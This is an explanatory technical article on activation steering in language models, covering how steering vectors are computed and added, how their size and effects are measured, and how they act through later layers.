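# Steering vectors as a minimal intervention: why a small added vector changes so much of what a language model writes

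## How a steering vector is added to a language model

A steering vector is a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, that researchers add to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to change the text it produces. Researchers have used these vectors to push a model towards a topic such as weddings, to make its answers more flattering, and to raise or lower how often it refuses requests. The technique is also called activation steering or activation engineering. It requires no further training of the model and leaves the billions of numbers in the model file unchanged.

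### From a prompt to the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens can be whole words or smaller parts of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024), and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The numbers below are the dimensions that paper gives for the 8-billion-parameter version, Llama 3 8B.

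Steering acts on a model's activations, which are vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer while it runs. Activations depend on the text, whereas the model's parameters, also called weights, are numbers that training has fixed and that the model file stores. Nearly all of the parameters are in large matrices.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the whole computation, which goes roughly as follows. The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. In Llama 3 8B a row holds 4,096 numbers, and this figure is the model's width. The resulting vector then passes through a stack of 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers call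 it the feed-forward network). Neither block replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it:

x_mid = x + Attention(x and the earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as the channel through which all layers communicate. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

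The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel (32 per layer in Llama 3 8B). For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by a query matrix to get a query. It also multiplies the residual stream at that token and every earlier one by a key matrix to get keys. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. These weights form the attention pattern, which determines how much the current token draws on each of these tokens. Two more matrices, value and output, determine what content the head copies, and Elhage and colleagues stress that this is separable from where the head copies it from.

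The MLP block works on one token at a time. A first matrix expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, a non-linear function damps some of these and lets others through, and a second matrix reduces the result to 4,096. Ferrando and colleagues interpret each column of the first matrix as detecting a pattern in the residual stream, and the matching row of the second matrix as what the block adds when that pattern is present. Each matrix holds about 58.7 million weights (4,096 × 14,336).

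After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream at the final token into a raw score, or logit, for each of the 128,000 vocabulary entries. The softmax function turns the logit zᵢ of each token i into a probability by dividing exp(zᵢ) by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. The program then either samples a token from these probabilities or picks the most probable one (greedy decoding), appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. A 200-word answer takes a few hundred rounds.

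### The addition itself

Steering inserts one line into this procedure:

h' = h + αv

Steering replaces h, the residual stream for one token at one chosen layer, with h' = h + αv. The steering vector v has the same number of coordinates as h and is added coordinate by coordinate, after being multiplied by a single number α, the steering strength. The layers above then receive h' instead of h. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) give this as the basic form of the method in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*. Plain addition is still the usual choice, but they point out that it changes the length of h as well as its direction, and they describe an alternative that rotates h towards a target without changing its length.

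Setting α to 0 leaves the model's behavior unchanged, which gives experimenters a control. A negative α steers the model away from the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this use for persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. If fine-tuning has given a model an unwanted trait, an engineer can subtract the trait's vector while the model runs.

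In code, a steering vector is added with a hook, a small function that intercepts a layer's output, adds αv and passes on the sum. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which hooks on three layers stay active throughout generation and repeat the addition at every new token. Later layers process the added term just as they process anything earlier layers have written into the residual stream. The model's weights don't change, and unlike an instruction in the prompt, the vector adds no text. Removing the hook restores the original model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes steering as a reversible form of adaptation.

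The common advice is to add the vector at a layer near the middle of the model. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried all 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and found the largest effect on seven behaviours at and around layer 13. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds its vector at layer 40, explaining that half of the network can still act on the change. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses a later layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. These choices are rules of thumb, and most researchers still test a range of layers for each new model.

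Papers agree less on which tokens should receive the vector. *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds it at every position, including those in the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the prompt. *Steering Awareness* adds it once, at the last token of the prompt, so it can influence later words only through the attention blocks.

The size of the added vector depends on both α and the length of v. *From Behavior to Mechanism* scales v to length one, so α equals the size of the added vector. *Steering Awareness* deliberately does not rescale v, so α = 2 adds twice the raw difference between two sets of activations. Values of α are therefore not directly interchangeable between papers.

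### Computing the vector from examples

The most common way to obtain v is to subtract one average from another. The researcher collects texts with the trait and texts without it, runs the model on both sets, records the activations at the chosen layer, and computes

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it).

This is the difference-in-means vector. A toy model with only three numbers in its residual stream is enough to show why it works. Suppose the trait is a favourable opinion, and that two favourable and two unfavourable sentences produce these (invented) activations at their last token:

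| Text | Side | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The concert was wonderful | with | (3, 4, 1) |
| The lunch was wonderful | with | (3, 0, 2) |
| The concert was dreadful | without | (−1, 4, 2) |
| The lunch was dreadful | without | (−1, 1, 1) |

The favourable sentences average (3, 2, 1.5) and the unfavourable ones (−1, 2.5, 1.5), so v = (4, −0.5, 0). The first coordinate of v is large because it differs between the two sides. The second mostly tracks the topic, high for concerts and low for lunches, and it nearly cancels because each side has one sentence on each topic. The third cancels only when both pairs are used. The concert sentences alone would have given (4, 0, −1) and the lunch sentences alone (4, −1, 1), and the −1 and +1 average to 0.

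The model now processes some new text whose activation at this layer is h = (0, 3, 1). With α = 0.5, the steered activation is (0, 3, 1) + 0.5 × (4, −0.5, 0) = (2, 2.75, 1). This moves the activation by half the distance between unfavourable and favourable text and hardly changes the topic coordinate. With α = −0.5, the steered activation would be (−2, 3.25, 1).

Real datasets follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of multiple-choice questions, each written once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the answer that does not. The two versions differ in a single token, and the activation is recorded at that token. Computing one vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor, because the model only has to run forwards. Chen and colleagues instead average the activations over all tokens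 of an answer. For persona vectors, an automatic pipeline needs only a short description of the trait in ordinary language and ends in the same subtraction.

The subtraction captures whatever distinguishes the two sets, including differences the researchers didn't intend. If all the favourable sentences had been about concerts and all the unfavourable ones about lunches, v would have represented much about concerts as well as favourability. Researchers match the pairs carefully to avoid this.

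### Training the vector

The other route treats v as something to learn. The researcher chooses a goal, for instance that the model should give high probability to a set of target texts, and writes it as a loss:

L(v) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | the text before yₜ; θ, v)

where the yₜ are the tokens of the target text and θ stands for all of the model's weights. The optimisation runs over v alone. In each step the model processes the text with the current v in place, backpropagation works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of v, and gradient descent moves v a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The signal has to pass backwards through all the layers above the point of injection, but their weights stay frozen. For one vector in a model of width 4,096, training adjusts 4,096 numbers.

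Steering vectors can also be trained without a fixed target text. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the vectors to make the higher-scoring answers more probable. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) by default trains one vector at each layer from 5 to 20, sixteen in all, and keeps the rest of the model frozen. In its experiments, the vectors needed a much higher learning rate than ordinary fine-tuning of the same models.

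A difference-in-means vector is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of texts. A trained steering vector is optimized only to lower the loss, so it may not resemble the difference between any two texts a person could name. At run time, both kinds are added to the model's activations in the same way, as v in h' = h + αv.

### Three ways to change the weights instead

Full fine-tuning is further training in which every weight may change. The model starts with weights θ and ends with θ + Δθ. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) note in *LoRA* that Δθ has as many entries as θ. In their example, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, each new task would produce another 175 billion numbers to store. The training goal can be the same negative summed log-probability of target texts used to train a steering vector, but training can adjust all the model's weights instead of only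 the vector.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the change. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns an addition to it:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the product BA can act. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such as the query matrix in Llama 3 8B, rank 8 reduces the trainable numbers from 16.8 million to 65,536. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. For an input x, the layer computes Wx + BAx. The extra term depends on x, whereas αv is the same for every input, like a bias (a constant that a layer adds to its output). After training, an engineer can add BA to W and store the sum, so the model runs as fast as before.

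A weight edit changes chosen weights with a formula or a targeted optimisation instead of ordinary training. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Its developers meant it as a tool for understanding how a model stores knowledge, not as a practical way to train large models. It alters one fact at a time, in one direction only, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and the same statement with the Space Needle as subject need separate edits. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the steps. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP block as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k* is the input that reaches this matrix when the model processes the subject of the fact. Gradient descent then finds a value v* that, as the output of the matrix, makes the model name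 the new object, such as England instead of France. The last step adds a matrix Δ to the original matrix W so that (W + Δ)k* ≈ v*. As *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains, Δ is rank-one because it is the product of one column vector and one row vector, and it is added to a single matrix in a middle layer.

### Where the method came from

The idea of steering a network by changing its internal state is older than today's chat models. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to image generators of the mid-2010s, in which moving an internal vector along a fixed direction changed a facial expression, and to a 2017 language model in which a single unit controlled the sentiment of its text.

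The term "steering vector" in its present sense goes back to *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). Subramani, Suresh and Peters used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 768, and trained a separate vector for each sentence they wanted the frozen model to write out. They scored the output with BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which a perfect copy scores 100. Vectors at layers 6 and 7 scored 100 when added at every token and above 99 when added only at the first. The score was 34 at the embedding layer and below 7 just before the unembedding, which is some of the earliest evidence for preferring middle layers. They also averaged the trained vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and used the difference to turn negative sentences positive. Subtracting means therefore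 dates back to this first paper, although each vector being averaged had to be trained separately.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made steering vectors without optimisation. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the activations near the beginning of the user's prompt. In their best-known example, the unsteered model continued the prompt "I hate you because" by calling the other person disgusting. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, the model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

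Turner and colleagues recommended adding the vector at middle layers, but when they tested a wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL, which has 48, it worked best at layer 6. Panickssery and colleagues objected that a vector from a single pair of prompts did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, so they averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. Most researchers who compute a vector from examples now use a method close to theirs.

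A steering vector is tiny compared with the model whose output it changes. GPT-2-XL has 1.5 billion parameters, and activation addition supplies it with 1,600 numbers for each position it touches. The ratio is more lopsided in newer models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model from Alibaba, as having 9.65 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, so a steering vector for one of its layers has one entry for every 2.4 million weights. Steering leaves those weights unchanged and uses a single addition, with the same vector for every prompt, yet its effect on the text can be obvious from the first sentence.

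## What counts as a small change and what counts as a large effect

A steering vector has exactly as many entries as the activation it is added to. Its number of entries is tiny only in comparison with the number of weights in the model, which the vector does not change. "Large effect" is just as ambiguous as "small change". A vector can barely change the probabilities for the next token and still change nearly every hundred-token text, and it can change every text without producing the behaviour the researcher wanted.

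### Four measures of smallness

A change to a model can be small in at least four senses:

- It alters few of the stored weights.
- It takes few numbers to describe.
- It is short compared with the activation it joins.
- Little of the later computation receives it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a steering vector at one layer changes none of the stored weights. The vector consists of 4,096 numbers, which is about 0.00005% of the parameter count and takes up 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A separate vector at every layer brings the total to 131,072 numbers. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at every layer in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, and reported that the vectors amounted to about 0.0016% of an 8-billion-parameter model.

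LoRA and weight edits change many weights, but far fewer numbers are enough to describe the changes. For example, a rank-one edit like ROME's can change all 58.7 million entries of an MLP block's second matrix, the down-projection, but a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 14,336, or 18,432 in total, describe the edit completely.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts the parameters each kind of change needs in a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs. An unrestricted change to the weights and bias needs d_in × d_out + d_out, LoRA of rank r needs r × (d_in + d_out), and a steering vector needs d_out. The table below applies these counts to Llama 3.1 8B. Its figure for LoRA on the whole model comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which gives 3 million parameters as the minimum for ordinary LoRA on a Llama 3 model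 of this size.

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Stored weights altered | Numbers needed to describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 0 | 4,096 |
| Steering vector at every layer | 0 | 131,072 |
| Rank-one edit of one down-projection | up to 58.7 million | 18,432 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on one down-projection | up to 58.7 million | 147,456 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on all attention and MLP matrices | up to 7 billion | about 3 million |
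| Full fine-tuning | up to 8 billion | about 8 billion |

The zeros in the table depend more on where engineers store the change than on how big it is. An engineer could also store a steering vector in the model file as a bias, as Sinii and colleagues do.

The earlier a change enters the model, the more of the computation it reaches. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, and most often chose layer 13, counting from 0. A vector added there passes through 18 more layers and the unembedding matrix. Together these hold about 4.5 billion weights, a little over half of the model, and all of them process a changed input at every steered token. An edit to the down-projection of layer 13 reaches the same 18 layers, while a vector added after the last layer reaches only the unembedding matrix. A change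 that reaches many layers may still have little effect, because those layers may respond weakly to the added direction or cancel it.

### Size relative to the activation

The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the norm of αv by the norm of the activation h gives the size of the addition relative to the activation. Raj calls this ratio the relative perturbation strength, and Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, calls essentially the same ratio the perturbation magnitude.

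A steering strength means little until it is divided by the typical norm of the activations. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) steers moral reasoning with vectors scaled to length one, using α = 60 in a Qwen model and α = 2 in a Llama model. Relative to the typical activation norm in each model, these strengths are the same. In Qwen this norm was about 430 at layer 10, so the ratio is 60/430, or about 0.14. The norm was that large partly because the experimenters had compressed the weights to four bits, which inflates it.

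Even before scaling, a steering vector can be much shorter than the activations it is added to. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) computes difference-in-means vectors between fearful and neutral inputs to a model that processes both images and text. The vectors had norms of 33 to 59 in layers where the activations had norms of roughly 244 to 391, so they were about one-seventh as long as the activations.

Whether one-seventh is small again depends on the comparison. Adding a perpendicular vector one-seventh as long as the activation turns the activation by only about 8 degrees and lengthens it by 1%. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, however, a vector of that length is as large as the entire average difference between fearful and neutral inputs. The same paper rejects a scale on which α = 1 would mean a vector as long as the activation. Such a vector would be about seven times larger than any contrast in the data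 and would push the model into degenerate text.

*Rule vs. Consequence* also checks whether steered activations stay within their usual range. At α = 60, 94.2% of their coordinates lay within three standard deviations of the unsteered average. The paper counts this as in range, but the other 5.8% fell outside, compared with about 0.3% expected without steering if the values were normally distributed.

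Activation norms also differ between layers of the same model. In a 2-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured a norm of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients steered about 2.5 times as strongly at the later layer, and the text became incoherent. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) accounts for such differences by multiplying the vector by the norm of each token's activation. Its α is then a fraction between 0 and 1 that means the same thing at every layer and in every model.

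One steering vector has only 0.00005% as many numbers as Llama 3.1 8B has parameters, but a typical vector is more than a tenth as long as the activation it is added to. Across 56 steering settings in four models, Raj found that a higher ratio of vector length to activation length went with worse prediction of ordinary encyclopaedia text (a rank correlation of 0.82). Length is a poorer guide to whether the vector has the intended effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between the size of the difference between the two sets of examples and how well the resulting vector steered.

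### Measuring the effect

The most direct measure of effect compares the probabilities for the next token with and without the vector, before the program picks anything. The usual summary is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the unsteered probability of token i, qᵢ is its steered probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if steering changes no probabilities, and it grows as steering takes probability away from tokens that were likely before.

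A small change to a logit can have a large effect on these probabilities. Suppose a token has a probability of 10%, and some change adds 3 to its logit and leaves all other logits alone. The softmax function exponentiates the logits, so the token's weight in the sum grows by a factor of e³, or about 20.1. Its new probability is

0.1 × 20.1 / (0.1 × 20.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.69.

The token went from 10% to 69%, and every other token dropped to about a third of its former probability. The KL divergence is 0.77. Had the token started at 0.1%, the same addition would have raised it only to 2%, with a KL divergence of 0.016. The same shift in a logit can therefore decide the next word or hardly matter, depending on how likely the token already was.

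A text is a long series of token choices, so small shifts in their probabilities add up. If steering has a 3% chance of changing the token at each step, the probability that a 100-token text stays the same is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. About half of texts would diverge by the 23rd token.

The shift in probabilities behind a large change in text can be very small. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and steering changes this to 53% and 47%. If the steered and unsteered runs use the same random numbers, they pick different tokens 3% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.002. A weak intervention can change so much of what a model writes partly because the model makes hundreds of choices in each answer, and every choice becomes part of the input for the next.

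The 3% calculation assumes that the chance of a change is the same at every token. In real text many tokens are nearly certain, such as the second half of a familiar name, and the changes cluster at the few places where several tokens are plausible. After the first change the model is continuing a different text, so later tokens may differ even if the vector has no further influence. Comparing the two texts position by position exaggerates the difference, because one inserted word shifts everything after it. An experimenter can avoid this by running the steered and unsteered models on the same fixed text and counting the positions where their most probable next tokens differ.

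Researchers measure the rate of the target behaviour to check whether the text changed in the intended way, because neither the KL divergence nor the share of changed tokens shows this. Srivastav steers models from one language to another and measures the share of Chinese characters in the output. Raj gives the model two answers and records the probability of the one that shows the behaviour.

One of Srivastav's examples shows how much these measures can differ. The prompt is an English sentence about Dr. Ehud Ur, a professor of medicine in Halifax. Without steering, the Qwen model replies that Ur is not a professor there. With a vector towards Chinese added at layer 12, the reply is still entirely in English but now describes Ur as a professor. Steering at the same strength at layer 17 produces a reply almost entirely in Chinese. The vector at layer 12 therefore changed most of the words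 and a factual claim but had no effect on the target behaviour, which was writing in Chinese.

A high rate can mislead in the opposite direction. Srivastav also gave the small Qwen model 200 school science questions. Under strong steering, every response contained Chinese reasoning, but none contained a valid final answer. Xu and colleagues therefore score the pull towards the target concept (preference) separately from coherence and fitness for the task (utility). Results also depend on the format of the test. Raj's vectors for hallucination shifted the probabilities of fixed answers in the intended directions. But when the models wrote freely, steering towards or away from hallucination slightly raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a 0–4 scale.

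### Why two unsteered samples are the baseline

Texts also differ without steering, because the program normally samples tokens at random. Suppose the next token is one of two, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Two independent runs of the unsteered model then pick different tokens 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If a text contains ten such choices and every other token is certain, the chance that two runs produce the same text is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%.

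If a researcher compares one steered text with one unsteered text for each prompt and finds that 86% of the pairs differ, the differences might be due entirely to chance. Sampling twice without the vector shows how much unsteered texts differ from each other. Steering has had an effect only to the extent that steered texts differ from unsteered ones by more than this baseline. Rates of behaviour need a baseline too. If one batch of unsteered answers mentions weddings 4% of the time and another batch 6%, a steered rate of 7% is weak evidence that the vector had an effect.

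Greedy decoding removes this noise because the unsteered model gives the same text on every run. Srivastav uses it and so needs only one unsteered text per prompt. But greedy decoding distorts the size of small effects. A shift doesn't show in the text if the most likely token stays the same, while a tiny shift that reverses the order of two nearly tied top tokens changes the word on every run.

### Does the parameter count predict the effect?

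The smallest change to a model, by number of weights, is a change to one weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that this can be enough to wreck a model. When they set a single entry of one down-projection matrix to zero in Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, the model's output turned to gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, about what guessing would achieve. Its perplexity on web text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, rose from 7 to 764. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

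Yu and colleagues then restored this "super weight" and instead set 7,000 other large weights to zero, including some larger than it. This lowered average accuracy by less than one point, a far smaller effect than zeroing the super weight alone.

The other measures of smallness help explain why. The super weight is in layer 2, counting from 0, so almost the entire network uses its output. It multiplies an already unusually large input, producing an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream. This value persists through all later layers whatever the prompt. Removing the weight cuts the value by 75%, so changing one weight in 7 billion makes a very large change to an activation. This explains only part of the effect, because when Yu and colleagues removed the weight and restored the enormous value by hand, average accuracy recovered only to about 50%.

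The damage also shows in the next-token probabilities. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most probable token was "the", at 9%. Across 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and the probability of a comma rose about tenfold.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models. They removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for four of the models, and three weights from the fifth, Llama 3 8B. None of the five could then predict text well. Setting the two largest down-projection weights to zero in five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal, but this second test didn't look for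 them the way Yu and colleagues do, which is by finding spikes in the activations and not large weights. The test does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

Super weights seem to be rarer in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in these models. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for super weights and set the candidates to zero. Of the models tested, only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text.

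The number of weights changed can be a poor guide to the effect, even when training chooses their new values instead of setting them to zero. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion parameters that answered 61% of a set of science questions correctly before training. When they trained only the 4,096 top-ranked super weights, accuracy fell to 26%, close to guessing. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix, it rose to 64%. They ran the random version only once, but the gap is wide. 4,096 also happens to be the number of entries in one steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B.

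To test whether the size of a steering vector alone explains its effect, an experimenter can add a random vector of the same norm at the same layer. If size were all that mattered, the two would work equally well. In Srivastav's experiment on the small Qwen model, a vector towards Chinese at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal norm. In the other direction, the real vector cut the share from 89% to 0.1%, while the random one left it at 87%.

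Raj repeated this test on a larger scale, using 20 random vectors for each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength. The real vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points in the intended direction, while random vectors of equal norm moved it by 0.1. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, found little or no effect in five of six models when both directions defining the plane were random.

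However, Srivastav notes that random vectors make some larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English, so the real vector has to have a larger effect than this drift. A random vector of equal norm may also disturb the model's output less than the real one does, which would make the comparison too easy. Raj therefore also adjusted random vectors until they caused the same KL divergence as the real vector on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. Their average effect remained small, at most 1.4 percentage points in any of the four models. *SteerCheck* (2026) matched random vectors in a similar way and found that they had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, so about a quarter of what looked like steering in that setting may have been general disturbance.

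In another control, the researcher shuffles the examples' labels by swapping the "with" and "without" sides of randomly chosen pairs, then computes the vector as before. Raj's shuffled vectors also had almost no effect on average. *SteerCheck* warns that this control is less reliable than it seems, because a shuffled vector often still points partly along the original direction or against it.

Two vectors of the same length can differ in effect, even when both come from sensible methods. Srivastav compared a difference-in-means vector with one from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. At the same length, the difference-in-means vector switched the small Qwen model from English to Chinese in 11% of cases, and the principal component vector did so in 25%.

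The fraction of parameters trained predicts how much memory the training needs. For a 14.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Sinii and colleagues trained 245,000 numbers instead of all the weights, and the memory for the optimiser's records fell from 13.8 gigabytes to 240 kilobytes. But the fraction alone predicts little about the effect. Training one vector per layer, 131,072 numbers in total, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all of the improvement in mathematics that full fine-tuning gave it, but gave the base version of the same model only about 70%. Morris and colleagues raised another model's score on school mathematics from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters. Deleting a single weight made Llama-7B useless. Predicting what a change will do to the text requires knowing at least its direction, its length relative to the activation, and the layer where it is added.

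## How the added vector reaches the words

A steering vector can change the next token directly or through the layers above it. The direct route exists because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so αv is still part of the sum at the unembedding matrix. The indirect route exists because every later attention and MLP block computes its update from an input that now contains αv, so the updates change too. The final state h_L of a steered token therefore changes by

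h'_L − h_L = αv + (the sum of the changes in all later updates).

The effect can also outlast the vector, because each chosen token becomes input for the next step.

### The direct effect on the logits

The unembedding matrix W_U has one row uᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary. Leaving normalisation aside, the logit of token i is the dot product uᵢ · h_L, so the direct effect on it is

Δzᵢ = α(uᵢ · v),

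or Δz = αW_U v for the whole vocabulary. This shift is the same for every prompt and every position. After the softmax function, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens becomes

p'ᵢ / p'ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ) × exp(α(uᵢ − uⱼ) · v).

Suppose α = 1 and u · v is 2 for "wedding" and 0 for "meeting". Steering then multiplies the odds of "wedding" against "meeting" by e², or about 7.4, in every sentence. Like any logit shift, this changes the text mainly where the favoured token was already plausible.

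*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model with no layers between the steered state and the logits. In that model, a difference-in-means vector shifts the logits in proportion to their difference between contexts with and without the trait. Real models also normalise the residual stream before each block and before the unembedding matrix. Llama models, for instance, divide it by its root mean square and multiply each coordinate by a trained constant. A long steering vector raises the root mean square, which shrinks the contribution of everything else in the stream.

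A vector added at the last layer can affect the words only by the direct route, because no block comes after it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one vector at a time, at each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers then tested each vector on six mathematics benchmarks. Without steering, the Qwen model averaged 14.3% when it sampled its answers. The last-layer vector raised this average to 29.4%, achieving a little over half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

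The researchers compared the vector with the rows of the unembedding matrix to find out which tokens it favoured. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The closest match was the token "To", at 0.37. On 1,000 prompts, "To" also had the largest increases in probability. These were concentrated at the first token of the answer, even though the researchers added the same vector at every token.

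The researchers then removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the answer. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about 75% of the gain from the last-layer vector. Training had mostly stored a preference for that opening word in the vector's several thousand numbers.

In Llama the last-layer vector helped much less, raising accuracy from 11.7% to 14.7%. It had no close match in the vocabulary (the highest cosine similarity was 0.12), but it mainly promoted "Step" as the first token. Starting the answer with "Step" also improved accuracy, and under greedy decoding it helped more than the vector did. The researchers suggest that the vector does some harm later in the answer because it continues to affect the output after the first token.

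### What happens on the way up

Most other layers of the Qwen model produced better vectors than the last layer, with average accuracies between 35% and 40%. In Llama, the best single layer, layer 9, reached 24.7%. The extra accuracy must come from what later layers do with the vector.

For some tasks, such as giving the past tense of a verb, a vector's direct effect on the logits can't be enough, because a fixed shift can't favour both "walked" after "walk" and "sang" after "sing". Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 12 simple tasks, including this one and naming a country's capital. Nadaf multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promoted, and the lists were incoherent even for vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, about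 twenty layers before the unembedding matrix could extract the answers from the model's activations.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* tracks a vector through the later layers by subtracting the unsteered activations from the steered ones at each layer. If the layers passed the vector on unchanged, this difference would be the same for every token. It was nearly the same one layer later, where the cosine similarity between each token's difference and the average difference was at least 0.8, but the similarity then fell. For a vector added at the first layer of the Qwen model, it was 0.96 one layer later, 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.57 at the last layer.

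A cosine of 0.31 means that the part common to all tokens makes up only about a tenth of the squared length of a typical difference (0.31² ≈ 0.10). The other nine-tenths varies from token to token, even though the same vector was added at every one.

Early vectors also don't turn into the vectors that training finds at later layers. At layer 15, the difference caused by the layer-14 vector had a cosine of 0.53 with the vector trained there. By layer 19, its cosine with that layer's trained vector had fallen to 0.13. The paper concludes that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. Vectors from all but the last layer still push the final state in similar directions. Just before the unembedding matrix, the average differences for any two of these injection layers had a cosine of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the rest.

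Normalisation can reduce a steering vector's effect. The Qwen vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, while those at neighbouring layers reached 35.5% and 38.2%. The researchers traced the problem to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. When they trained a vector to be added just after that step, most of the shortfall disappeared.

### Why attention passes on a constant

In an attention head, the vector can affect what content the head copies and where it copies from. The content is the simpler case. Let a_tj be the attention weight that token t gives to token j, and let W_V and W_O be the head's value and output matrices. Without normalisation, the head adds W_O W_V Σⱼ a_tj hⱼ to the residual stream at token t. Adding αv at every position gives

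W_O W_V Σⱼ a_tj (hⱼ + αv) = W_O W_V Σⱼ a_tj hⱼ + αW_O W_V v,

because the attention weights sum to one. A head that spreads its attention 70%, 20% and 10% over three tokens collects the extra term in three portions, and a head that attends to one token collects it all at once. The total is the same. This remains true if steering changes the attention weights, since the new weights also sum to one. Each head thus adds a second constant vector to the stream, in a direction set by its own matrices.

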